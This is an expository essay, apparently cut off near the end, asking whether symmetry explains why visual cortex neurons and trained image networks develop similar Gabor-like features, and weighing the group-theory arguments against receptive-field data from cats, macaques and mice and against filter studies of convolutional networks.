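# Do brains and artificial neural networks learn similar features because of symmetry?

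## The claim and the terms it needs

Universality, or convergent learning, is the hypothesis that separately trained or evolved systems arrive at similar internal features. The standard example comes from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many neurons there respond strongly to an edge or a few stripes at one orientation and weakly to the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described such neurons in cats in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, and later found them in monkeys. Other laboratories found them in mice.

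Artificial neural networks acquire similar detectors when trained on photographs. These networks consist of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on some function of that sum. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody sets them by hand to detect stripes. Yet detectors for oriented stripes appear in the early layers of many different image networks, alongside detectors for colour contrast. Olah and colleagues generalised this observation into a conjecture in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on how to interpret the internals of image networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

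In the abstract of *Symmetry and Universality*, a 2023 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sophia Sanborn attributes convergent learning to symmetry. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after it moves to the left, so a system that recognizes cats should give the same answer for every shifted copy. Sanborn presented a proof that networks trained on such tasks must learn particular features, the harmonics of the task's group of transformations. For shifts, the harmonics are sinusoids, and a small patch cut from a sinusoid looks much like the stripes that activate a cortical neuron.

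This explanation bundles together three claims that need different kinds of support.

The likeness claim is that the features in brains and in networks are alike. Only measurement can support it, and the measurements are less uniform than the standard example suggests. Niell and Stryker (2008), in *Highly selective receptive fields in mouse visual cortex*, found the same broad classes of neuron in mice that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. But Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, report that mouse neurons often respond most strongly to patterns more complicated than the plain stripes typical of primates. The claim also needs a standard for what counts as alike. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so any fair comparison has to ignore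 the order of the units.

The sufficiency claim is that invariance is enough to produce such features. If a system has a suitable form and its output stays the same when its input is shifted, it must contain sinusoids. A mathematical proof can establish this without data from brains.

The causal claim is that invariance produced the features that researchers find in brains and trained networks. Even if those features are alike and invariance is sufficient to produce them, something else may have produced them. A dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, but many forest fires are started by lightning. To support the causal claim, experiments would have to change the pressure towards invariance, hold everything else fixed, and show that the features change. Talks on the subject tend to present the mathematical and empirical parts as one finding. In the physics colloquium *Symmetry in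 Brains and Machines*, for example, Miolane describes brains and machines as converging on the same "universal representations" in the task of composing the elements of a group.

### Receptive fields and the Gabor function

The term receptive field now usually means the whole pattern of input that affects the response of a neuron or an artificial unit, including the places where light suppresses the response. If the unit is linear, its receptive field is its list of weights. Lindeberg's *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* (2013) traces the term to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for the area of skin where a stimulus could set off a reflex. Haldan Hartline later applied it to vision, for the area of the retina that light must strike to make a given nerve cell fire.

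Hubel and Wiesel sorted the neurons they recorded into two classes. A simple cell has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it. It adds up the light in these regions roughly linearly, and excitation and inhibition balance under even illumination. A complex cell does not meet these criteria. It also responds best to a stripe of a certain orientation, but its response depends much less on where the stripe falls.

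The usual mathematical model of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor function, a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian window:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

where $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$. The angle $\theta$ sets the orientation of the stripes, $\lambda$ their wavelength and $\psi$ their phase, which decides whether a bright stripe, a dark stripe or an edge sits at the centre. The number $\sigma$ gives the width of the window and $\gamma$ its elongation. The cosine on its own would cover the entire plane with stripes. The exponential factor confines them to a small patch.

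### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. More exactly, it has a rule for combining any two elements $g$ and $h$ into an element $gh$ of the same set. The rule is associative, so $g(hk)=(gh)k$. The set includes an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse, which undoes it. For example, the shifts of a ring of $n$ pixels form a group with $n$ elements. Shifting by three places and then by two is the same as shifting by five, and shifting by $n$ places returns every pixel to its original position. Most of the theory starts with a ring because it has no edges, whereas shifting a real photograph pushes some pixels out of the frame.

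A group action specifies what each element of the group does to a set of objects. The same abstract shift can act on an image by moving its pixels, or on a row of neurons by moving the pattern of activity along the row. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023), which contains the proof behind Sanborn's talk, defines the two properties the argument depends on. A function $f$ is invariant if $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$ for every $g$ and every input $x$, so transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$, so transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. The average brightness of an image is invariant to shifts. Blurring is equivariant to shifts, since blurring a shifted image gives the same result as shifting a blurred one.

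A single simple cell is neither invariant nor equivariant, because it stops responding when a stripe moves off its excitatory region. An array of identical simple cells, one at each position, is equivariant. A complex cell is nearly invariant, but only to small shifts.

### Why shifts lead to sinusoids

Most of the arguments about symmetry and learned features rely on one fact of algebra: any linear map that commutes with shifts has sinusoids as eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A map commutes with shifts, or is equivariant to them, if shifting the input and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then shifting the output.

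Bamieh (2018) derives this fact from scratch in the tutorial *Discovering Transforms*. Let $S$ be the shift by one place on a ring of $n$ pixels, so that $(Sw)_j=w_{j+1}$, and let $w$ be an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. Then each entry of $w$ is $\mu$ times the one before it. Going $n$ steps round the ring multiplies the first entry by $\mu^n$ and leads back to that same entry, so $\mu^n=1$. The solutions are the $n$ complex numbers $\mu_k=e^{2\pi i k/n}$ with $k=0,1,\dots,n-1$, and the eigenvector for $\mu_k$ is $(1,\mu_k,\mu_k^2,\dots)$. Its real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine that complete $k$ cycles round the ring. The $\mu_k$ are all different, so each has only one eigenvector, up to scale.

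Now take any matrix $M$ with $SM=MS$. Then $S(Mw)=M(Sw)=\mu\,(Mw)$, so $Mw$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ and must be a multiple of $w$. Every eigenvector of the shift is therefore an eigenvector of $M$.

A ring of four pixels is enough to see this at work. Consider the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Matrices of this form are called circulant, and they are exactly the matrices that commute with shifts. This one applies a crude blur, replacing each pixel's value with twice that value plus the values of its two neighbours.

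| Cycles round the ring ($k$) | Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,1,1,1)$ | 4 |
| 1 | $(1,i,-1,-i)$ | 2 |
| 2 | $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $(1,-i,-1,i)$ | 2 |

The eigenvalues, $2+2\cos(\pi k/2)$, are the discrete Fourier transform of the matrix's first column. The blur multiplies uniform brightness by four and removes the pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The two complex eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 combine into a real cosine, $(1,0,-1,0)$, and a real sine, $(0,1,0,-1)$. Any nonzero linear combination of these, such as $(1,1,-1,-1)$, is also an eigenvector, so the algebra determines the wave's frequency but not its phase.

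Sinusoids are always eigenvectors of a map that commutes with shifts, but they need not be the only ones. For example, the identity matrix commutes with shifts, and every vector is an eigenvector of it, including a single lit pixel. Symmetry singles out the sinusoids only when the map scales different frequencies by different amounts.

### Harmonics as numbers and as matrices

Shifting the $k$-th sinusoid of the four-pixel ring multiplies it by a number. For $k=1$, a shift by one place multiplies the wave by $i$, a shift by two places by $-1$, and a shift by three places by $-i$. Combining shifts corresponds to multiplying these numbers. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The numbers here form a representation whose matrices have a single entry.

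Single numbers do not suffice for every group. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: doing nothing, two rotations and three reflections. Rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating, whereas numbers give the same product in either order. One can write the six symmetries as $3\times3$ matrices that permute the corners, and Bamieh shows how far these simplify. The vector $(1,1,1)$ stays fixed under every permutation, which splits off a block of size one. What remains is the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. In suitable coordinates on that plane, a rotation by a third of a turn and one of the reflections become

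$$\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt]\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No direction in the plane stays the same up to scale under both, so the block cannot split any further. A representation that cannot be split is called irreducible. This one is also unitary, meaning that its matrices preserve lengths. In the general theory, a harmonic is an irreducible unitary representation. For a group whose elements commute, like the shifts, each harmonic assigns a number to each element, and the harmonics reproduce the ordinary Fourier waves. The triangle has three harmonics: the constant 1, the $2\times2$ block above, and a representation that assigns $-1$ to each reflection and 1 to everything else. A Fourier feature is a learned feature whose weights or responses follow a harmonic.

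### Learner invariance and data symmetry

The algebra applies to any map that commutes with shifts, whatever the map describes. Accounts of learning can use it in two ways, which give different explanations of the same weights.

One way symmetry can enter is through learner invariance, which means that the trained system's output stays the same when a group of transformations is applied to its input. Take a unit with complex weights $w$ and output $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$. Suppose that shifting the input never changes this output, for any real or complex input. Then shifting the weights only multiplies them by a number of magnitude one, so $w$ is an eigenvector of the shift and therefore a sinusoid. For example, with the weights $(1,i,-1,-i)$ and real pixels, the output is $(x_0-x_2)^2+(x_1-x_3)^2$. The image $(5,1,2,1)$ gives $9+0=9$, and its shifted copy $(1,5,1,2)$ gives $0+9=9$. Marchetti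 and colleagues prove a more general result of this type for any finite group and several kinds of network.

The other kind of symmetry is data symmetry, which means that the statistics of the images do not change under the group. Suppose that four independent light sources, each of variance 1, sit between the pixels of the ring, and that every pixel records the sum of the two sources next to it. Each pixel then has variance 2, neighbouring pixels have covariance 1, and opposite pixels have covariance 0, so the covariance matrix of these images is the matrix $M$ above. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns along which data vary most, computes the eigenvectors of this matrix. The first is uniform brightness, with variance 4, followed by the one-cycle waves, with variance 2 each.

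Nothing in this second learner is invariant. Its responses to the one-cycle waves are $x_0-x_2$ and $x_1-x_3$. These are 3 and 0 for the image $(5,1,2,1)$ and 0 and 3 for the shifted copy, so they depend on where the pattern lies. But the weights are the same as in the invariant unit, so one could not tell from the weights alone which of the two processes had produced them.

In practice, either property can also occur without the other. A network that reports an object's position may train on images with perfectly shift-symmetric statistics, but its output must change when the object shifts. A network that averages over all positions gives the same output when an image shifts, even if every training image has sky at the top and grass at the bottom.

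Sanborn's abstract refers to both. It attributes convergent learning to "the symmetries of natural data", which it defines as transformations that leave perceptual content unchanged, and then cites a proof about tasks that require invariance. A shifted image of a cat still shows a cat, but this makes a learner invariant to shifts only if its task rewards recognizing cats and not, say, locating them. *Harmonics of Learning* distinguishes the two more clearly. Marchetti and colleagues call their results "purely algebraic" because the results depend only on the learner's invariance. They contrast them with earlier theorems on sparse coding, a method that rebuilds each image from a few active features, where the outcome depends on the statistics of the data.

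This distinction matters for the evidence they survey. They note that stripe detectors appear in models trained to classify images, to predict the next frame of a film, to keep their responses steady over time, and to encode images efficiently. They take this breadth as a sign that symmetry is the common cause. They may well be right, but invariance of the output is unlikely to be that cause, because an efficient code has to preserve the position of things to reconstruct the image. Symmetry in the data could still be the cause.

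### From a global sinusoid to a local patch

Neither route directly explains the Gabor-like features found in the cortex. A harmonic of the shift group fills the whole ring or image with stripes of even strength, whereas a Gabor function occupies one small patch. A Gabor function is also not an eigenvector of the shift, because moving it by more than its own width produces a function that barely overlaps with the original and so cannot be a multiple of it. On the four-pixel ring, the most local pattern is the single lit pixel $(1,0,0,0)$, and $M$ turns it into $(2,1,0,1)$, which is not a multiple of it.

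Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that features in brains and networks often resemble localized versions of harmonics, and that their theory would need to be extended to cover these features. They suspect that groupoids, structures in which only some pairs of transformations combine, may provide the extension. Such an extension might be necessary to describe complex cells. A complex cell tolerates small shifts but not large ones. Since enough small shifts add up to a large one, the shifts it tolerates do not form a group.

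## Receptive fields in the primary visual cortex

The Gabor function describes simple cells in cats and macaques well, although many of these cells have receptive fields with fewer stripes than the standard example suggests. It describes mouse neurons less well. Several accounts explain how cortical neurons could acquire orientation tuning without learning any invariance.

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how their two classes of neuron, simple and complex cells, are wired. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Geniculate cells have small, roughly round receptive fields. ON cells respond when light in the centre of the field increases, and OFF cells respond when it decreases. In their scheme, which Ringach (2004) reviews, a simple cell receives signals from geniculate cells whose fields lie along a line, which gives it elongated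 ON and OFF regions. A complex cell then combines signals from simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position.

If the scheme is right, the tolerance of complex cells does not explain why simple cells detect stripes. Adding up rectified responses from many positions makes a neuron tolerant of small shifts whatever pattern the individual detectors respond to, including corners. The invariant unit with output $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$ needed sinusoidal weights because it had only one set of weights.

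### Gabor fits in cats and macaques

Jones and Palmer (1987), in *An evaluation of the two-dimensional Gabor filter model*, tested how well Gabor functions describe simple cells in cats. They mapped where light excited or inhibited each cell, and separately measured its response to different orientations and spatial frequencies (the number of stripes per degree of visual angle). For every cell, they found a Gabor function that matched the map, and the remaining error looked random, with no spatial structure. Most parameters from the two kinds of measurement agreed closely, as they should if the cells add up light linearly.

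Jones and Palmer inferred from these fits that evolution had arrived at an optimal way of sampling images in space and frequency together. A sinusoid has an exact frequency but no position, and confining it to a small window gives it a position but makes its frequency less exact. Gabor functions, in their complex-valued form, achieve the best possible compromise between exact position and exact frequency. This explanation accounts for the small window, which the symmetry argument leaves out, and it does not require any neuron to be invariant.

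In macaques the fields are much smaller, so even slight eye movements can spoil a map. *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Ringach, 2002) estimated that a movement of two minutes of arc could shift the apparent phase of a typical field by 48 degrees. Ringach showed anaesthetized animals a rapid sequence of gratings that varied in orientation, frequency and phase. To map a neuron's receptive field, Ringach weighted each grating by its correlation with the neuron's firing and added the weighted gratings together. Ringach discarded 37 of the 107 measurements because of signs of eye movement or unstable fits. Gabor functions described the receptive fields of the remaining 70 cells reasonably well, with small residuals in most cases.

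Gratings and small spots are artificial stimuli, and neurons might behave differently when an animal looks at ordinary scenes. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, therefore used photographs. They recorded from neurons in area 17, the primary visual cortex, and the neighbouring area 18 of cats, and fitted a small network model to each neuron's responses. They then fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields in the models. The Gabor functions missed a median of about 7% of the variance for 94 neurons in area 17 and 9% for 57 neurons in area 18, and more than 40% in the worst cases.

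These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the Gabor function fits. The network model multiplies its filter responses by a Gaussian map of the visual field, so part of the Gabor shape is built in. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted the filter without the map, the fits were substantially worse. But their method treats simple and complex cells alike, and Gabor functions fitted both. One parameter in the model distinguishes a purely linear cell from one that combines rectified detectors at several positions. This parameter varied continuously across the neurons, with no significant evidence of two separate groups.

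### Two numbers for the shape of a field

Two receptive fields can differ in position, orientation, size and phase and still have the same basic shape. To compare shapes alone, Ringach measured the Gaussian window in cycles of the wave inside it:

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f.$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the width of the window across the stripes, $\sigma_y$ its length along them, and $f$ the spatial frequency. In the earlier formula for the Gabor function, these are $\sigma$, $\sigma/\gamma$ and $1/\lambda$. Doubling the size of a field doubles $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ and halves $f$, so $n_x$ and $n_y$ stay the same.

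If a field has a bright stripe at its centre and $n_x=0.5$, the wave reaches its first trough at $\sigma_x$ from the centre, where the window still has 61% of its full height, so the bright stripe has a strong dark stripe on each side. If $n_x=0.1$, the wave first crosses zero at $2.5\sigma_x$, where the window has shrunk to 4%, so only one bright patch remains. If $n_y$ is also 0.1, the patch is round and has practically no orientation. At the other extreme, a harmonic of the shift group has no window, which corresponds to infinite $n_x$ and $n_y$.

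The macaque cells lay roughly along a single curve in the plane of $n_x$ and $n_y$, running from round patches near the origin to fields with several elongated stripes. Their median distance from the origin was 0.43, which corresponds to $n_x$ and $n_y$ of about 0.3 each if the two are equal. If the phase of such a cell puts an edge at the centre, its field has one bright and one dark region and almost nothing beyond them, because the next stripe would lie at $2.5\sigma_x$. This field can be described equally well as a patch of a sinusoid or as a bright patch next to a dark one.

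Round fields make up a substantial part of the population. Ringach notes that neurons with broad orientation tuning occur in all layers of the macaque's primary visual cortex. Nguyen and colleagues found numerous unoriented fields in cats. One had a round centre and a surround of opposite sign, and a Gabor function fitted it with only 9% of the variance unexplained. A good Gabor fit is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects stripes, because Gabor functions can also fit round fields.

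The cat and macaque data differ in some details. Ringach replotted Jones and Palmer's cat data and found a distribution similar to the macaque's but with slightly fewer stripes, perhaps because small spots of light reveal less of a field's faint edges than gratings do. In the cat data of Nguyen and colleagues, fields with small $n_x$ and $n_y$ followed the macaque curve, but those with larger values scattered, and few or none reached the largest values in the macaque. This may be a difference between species or an effect of the stimuli, since neurons with very narrow tuning might respond well to gratings but poorly to photographs.

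Phase is a further discrepancy. Earlier studies of cats had found all phases equally often, but cells in the macaque clustered around two types, those with a stripe at the centre and those with an edge. The most sharply tuned cells tended to have an edge. Shift symmetry leaves the phase of a wave undetermined, so some other constraint must explain this clustering. Ringach offered the data as a benchmark for theories of the cortex. The early sparse coding models in the same comparison reproduced the tendency towards edges but produced too many cells with stripes.

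### The images that most excite mouse neurons

Niell and Stryker's recordings suggested that neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex respond much like those of other species. Their selectivity was similar, and their tuning kept its form when the contrast of the stimulus changed. The neurons they identified as probably inhibitory were generally less selective and less linear. But a neuron can be selective for orientation without a Gabor function being its best stimulus. For example, it could respond more to vertical stripes than to horizontal ones and still respond most strongly to a corner.

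In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) searched directly for the stimulus that most excites each neuron. They showed 5,000 photographs to each of five awake mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons per animal with calcium imaging, which detects neural activity through changes in fluorescence. Overnight they trained a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, to predict each neuron's response. They then chose 150 neurons per mouse and, for each one, adjusted an image step by step to maximize the predicted response. Over the following days they showed the mice these images, called most exciting inputs, while recording from the same neurons.

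The images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. They also excited the neurons in the living animals, an important check because a network's predictions can be unreliable for images unlike its training data. Of 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to their most exciting input than to an image of their linear receptive field. This difference was statistically significant for 228 neurons, while ten responded significantly more strongly to the linear receptive field. In one mouse, the researchers also used the model to find the Gabor function predicted to excite each neuron most. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more strongly to the most exciting input than to this Gabor function, 93 of them significantly. Only two responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor function.

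At a given contrast, a perfectly linear neuron responds most strongly to a copy of its receptive field. The standard model of a complex cell, which combines two Gabor filters of different phase, also responds most strongly to a Gabor function. The mouse results therefore count against both models. The linear maps could still be right, because a map of the linear part of a neuron's response can look like a Gabor function even when the neuron responds most strongly to something else. Some of these maps did look like Gabor functions, and as linear filters they predicted responses better than the most exciting inputs did. The sample consisted of neurons whose responses were reliable and fairly easy to predict, so the proportions may not hold for the whole mouse cortex.

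If a neuron's best image has an irregular shape, such as a corner, different parts of its receptive field should respond best to different orientations. Fu and colleagues tested this in mice by showing small patches of drifting gratings in different parts of the field. The preferred orientation varied by up to 90 degrees within a single neuron, and it varied more in neurons whose best images were less like a Gabor function. The variation appeared in several layers of the cortex and in recordings of both electrical spikes and calcium signals.

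For macaque neurons, the most exciting inputs found by optimizing a predictive model were mostly Gabor-like. The mouse images were also produced by optimizing a predictive model, so comparing the two sets is more informative than comparing the mouse images with older macaque maps. The difference between the species is thus unlikely to result only from mapping one with linear methods and the other with a network.

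More complicated shapes do appear in the monkey's secondary visual cortex (V2), the next stage of processing. *Receptive field structure of monkey V2 neurons for encoding orientation contrast* (2002) reports that orientation tuning varied across the receptive field in 21 of 42 neurons, often with subregions tuned to nearly perpendicular orientations. Fu and colleagues suggest that complex selectivity emerges at an earlier stage of processing in the mouse, which would give the animal a faster but less general way to extract useful information. Walker and Sinz add that the small size of mice may limit how much computation their brains can do.

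The species difference is a problem for any account that relies on symmetry alone. Objects keep their identity when they move, whether a mouse or a monkey is looking at them. If this symmetry determined the features by itself, the two animals should have similar ones. Their features may plausibly differ because the two cortices differ in size and wiring, or because the animals use vision for different tasks. In that case, much of the explanation comes from the wiring or the tasks.

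### Random wiring

The orientation tuning of mouse neurons is also irregular in that it changes with spatial frequency. Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, imaged about 85 responsive neurons in each of five mice and showed them gratings of several spatial frequencies. On average, a neuron's preferred orientation shifted by 23 degrees when the stripes were wider than its preferred width and by 18.5 degrees when they were narrower. An ordinary Gabor function has the same preferred orientation at every frequency, but Ayzenshtat and colleagues reproduced the shift by tilting its Gaussian window 30 degrees relative to its stripes. Jones and Palmer had allowed for such a tilt in cats, but Ringach found that it improved the fit for only a few macaque cells.

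A tilted window describes the shape of the field but doesn't explain the tilt. In *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018) propose that the tilt arises by chance. In their simulated cortex, each neuron receives signals from randomly chosen ON and OFF geniculate cells with nearby receptive fields. These cells have no orientation preference, but a random sample of them is rarely perfectly balanced. A neuron that happens to receive more ON signals from the left of its field and more OFF signals from the right, for example, will respond best to vertical stripes.

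With many inputs, these imbalances should become small compared with the total signal. Pattadkal and colleagues solved this problem with strong inhibition, which cancels most of the input that does not depend on orientation. Their network's selectivity stayed about the same when they raised the number of inputs from 25 to 100.

In the network, wide and narrow stripes pick up different imbalances in the same set of inputs, so a neuron's preferred orientation should change with spatial frequency. In the simulation, preferred orientations at 0.04 cycles per degree had a correlation of 0.71 with those at 0.03, but no correlation with those at 0.01. To test this, the researchers recorded electrically from 38 mouse neurons and imaged 606 others. Some neurons shifted strongly and others hardly at all. Across the imaged population, the correlation fell by 0.46 between the same two comparisons, compared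 with 0.71 in the simulation, or 0.58 when the researchers limited the simulated recordings to 20 seconds.

This result shows that a cortex can have orientation tuning without precise wiring or learning from images, but not that the mouse cortex is wired at random. Pattadkal and colleagues point out that in real mice, neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, which their simulation leaves out. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, also found that neighbouring neurons have slightly more similar tuning than distant ones, like a degraded version of the orderly maps in cats and monkeys. Random wiring also does not explain the more regular receptive fields of cats and monkeys, where a neuron's preferred orientation changes little with the width of the stripes. It therefore explains how mouse neurons depart from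 the Gabor function better than it explains why macaque neurons resemble it.

### ON and OFF domains

Another account gives chance a smaller role and starts from how the inputs are arranged. In *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022) mapped receptive fields in six mice by flashing bright and dark squares. 27% of the neurons responded only to bright squares (ON) and 55% only to dark ones (OFF). Of the remaining 18%, about half were simple cells with separate bright and dark regions. ON and OFF neurons formed clusters on the cortical surface, and these clusters matched an uneven distribution of ON and OFF fields across the animal's view. Tring and colleagues think the unevenness comes from the geniculate input.

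They then tried to rebuild each simple cell's field by adding together the fields of the five nearest ON cells and the five nearest OFF cells, choosing a weight for each. In one data set, the rebuilt fields had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones. The two strongest ON cells supplied over 90% of the ON weight, and the two strongest OFF cells supplied over 90% of the OFF weight.

A short calculation shows why so few ingredients can be enough. Take a bright and a dark Gaussian patch, both of width $s$, with centres at $x=d$ and $x=-d$. Across the line between them, their sum is

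$$e^{-(x-d)^2/2s^2}-e^{-(x+d)^2/2s^2}=2e^{-d^2/2s^2}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\sinh\!\left(\frac{xd}{s^2}\right).$$

Two side-by-side Gaussian patches, identical except for their opposite signs, add up to a Gaussian window multiplied by a hyperbolic sine. A Gabor function with an edge at its centre is a Gaussian window multiplied by an ordinary sine. The two sines are nearly equal for small arguments, so if the patches are close together, their sum looks much like a Gabor function with one bright and one dark region, even though the construction uses no harmonics.

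The input also limits which fields can develop. If all the OFF patches in a neighbourhood lie to the left or right of the ON patches, no combination of one ON and one OFF patch gives a horizontal edge. Tring and colleagues conclude that the chance arrangement of inputs at each position limits the tuning available there. Shift symmetry alone would make every orientation equally available everywhere, so the receptive fields reflect the input's departures from that symmetry.

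The rebuilding test has two weaknesses. The researchers did not measure the connections, and ten adjustable weights can reproduce many simple shapes. They also assumed that neurons responding only to bright or only to dark squares reflect the geniculate input, which they had yet to confirm. Their account also leaves room for learning, since they suggest that ON and OFF inputs may compete under a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and that the more numerous type in each area tends to win. The arrangement of inputs would then limit which receptive fields could form, and activity would determine which of them did.

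### Tuning before visual experience

Simple cells can become tuned to orientation without learning from images. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* compares simple cells in visually naive ferrets with those in ferrets that had visual experience. The researchers aligned flickering bars with each cell's preferred orientation and recorded its membrane voltage. They could map a reliable receptive field for every simple cell they tested, even in the naive animals, whose neurons fired only weakly in response to the bars. Visual experience then reorganized the fields in space and time.

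This evidence rules out the simplest version of the learning account, in which each animal starts without tuned neurons and acquires them by looking at the world. It is consistent with two other versions.

Natural selection may have favoured wiring rules that produce oriented receptive fields because such fields help animals recognize objects in different positions. Invariance would then have shaped the cortex even though no individual animal learned it. Raising animals with unusual visual input could not test this hypothesis, because the selection took place in their ancestors. Jones and Palmer also appeal to evolution in their conclusion about efficient sampling, and the receptive fields themselves do not show which advantage selection favoured.

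The other possibility is that learning begins before the eyes open, when waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and make neighbouring cells fire together. A Hebbian rule could use these correlations to organize receptive fields without any images. In *Selective disruption of one Cartesian axis of cortical maps and receptive fields*, Cang, Niell and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked both this structured activity and ephrin-As, a family of molecules that guide growing nerve fibres. The mice had abnormal cortical maps and receptive fields along one axis of the visual field. Because they lacked both, the result does not isolate the contribution of the waves.

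Even if the cortex learns from the waves, they support data symmetry more directly than learner invariance. Waves with similar statistics across the retina would give a learner shift-symmetric data. But they contain no objects to recognize, so they provide no obvious reward for an output that stays the same when an object moves.

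## Filters in trained image networks and how their likeness to the brain is measured

With a trained network, unlike a cortex, researchers know that the weights started out random, can read every weight after training, and can repeat the training with another architecture or task. Any regular stripes that appear in the filters come from the architecture, the training images or the task. But the comparison with the brain is not fully independent, because Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells inspired the design of many image networks.

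### The first layer

The weights of a first-layer filter in a convolutional network can be viewed directly as a small picture. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, processes images in two separate branches. *Branch Specialization* describes black-and-white Gabor filters on one branch and low-frequency colour detectors on the other. InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier from Google, also has mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors in its first layer. Many of them look ragged, but those in another version of the network are much cleaner. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) think the difference is probably due to batch normalization, a step that rescales activity during training and gives the early layers a cleaner error signal.

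The Gabor filters in InceptionV1 mostly come in pairs with opposite signs. Units in the second layer add up the outputs of both filters in a pair, along with those of other Gabor filters with similar orientations. These units therefore respond to an edge whichever side is bright, and they keep responding when the edge shifts slightly, much like complex cells.

Convolution builds in two properties that a theory of symmetry ought to explain. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts whatever its filters look like, because it applies the same filters everywhere, and its filters are local because they are only a few pixels wide, too small to hold a wave that fills the image. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, has neither constraint. According to Olah and colleagues, such networks also learn Gabor filters when trained on a visual task,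 with many copies at different positions, orientations and scales. The small window of a convolutional filter therefore cannot be the only reason these features are local.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut the image into square patches and apply the same learned filters to each patch. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which introduced these networks, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021) displayed the main principal components of the filters and noted that they looked like a plausible basis for the fine structure within a patch. Principal components summarize the whole set, so they do not show how many individual filters resemble Gabor functions.

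Two networks can both contain Gabor filters without matching unit by unit. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained copies of one architecture from different random weights and paired units across the copies by how strongly their responses correlated. Only some units had close partners in the other copies. Groups of units often spanned similar spaces even where the individual units differed.

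On the four-pixel ring, for example, one network might learn the one-cycle waves $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, and another $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Each pair consists of sums and differences of the other, up to scale, so the two networks extract the same information. But on images with shift-symmetric statistics, the correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other never exceeds 0.71 in absolute value. Pairing single units therefore understates the agreement between networks whenever a symmetry leaves the axes undetermined, as shift symmetry does with phase.

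### Gaussian derivatives in ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that rivals transformers, filters across space and mixes channels in separate steps, which older networks combine. A channel is the map of one feature across the image. Each block first applies one filter of 7 × 7 pixels to each channel, a step called depthwise convolution, and then mixes the channels at each position separately. The depthwise filters therefore do all the spatial filtering within a block.

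Zahra Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of depthwise filters and found a few recurring shapes at every depth. They then searched the network ConvNeXt V2 Tiny for the smallest set of filters that could replace the rest, and accuracy remained stable until only eight were left. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) fitted mathematical functions to these eight. One is a round blob, and one sharpens the image by giving the centre and its surroundings opposite signs, similar to a difference of two Gaussians. Two are centred edge detectors, one for each axis of the image. The remaining four compute differences between neighbouring pixels and sit slightly off-centre, one in each direction.

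The centred edge detectors closely resemble the first derivative of a Gaussian, which is proportional to

$$x\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

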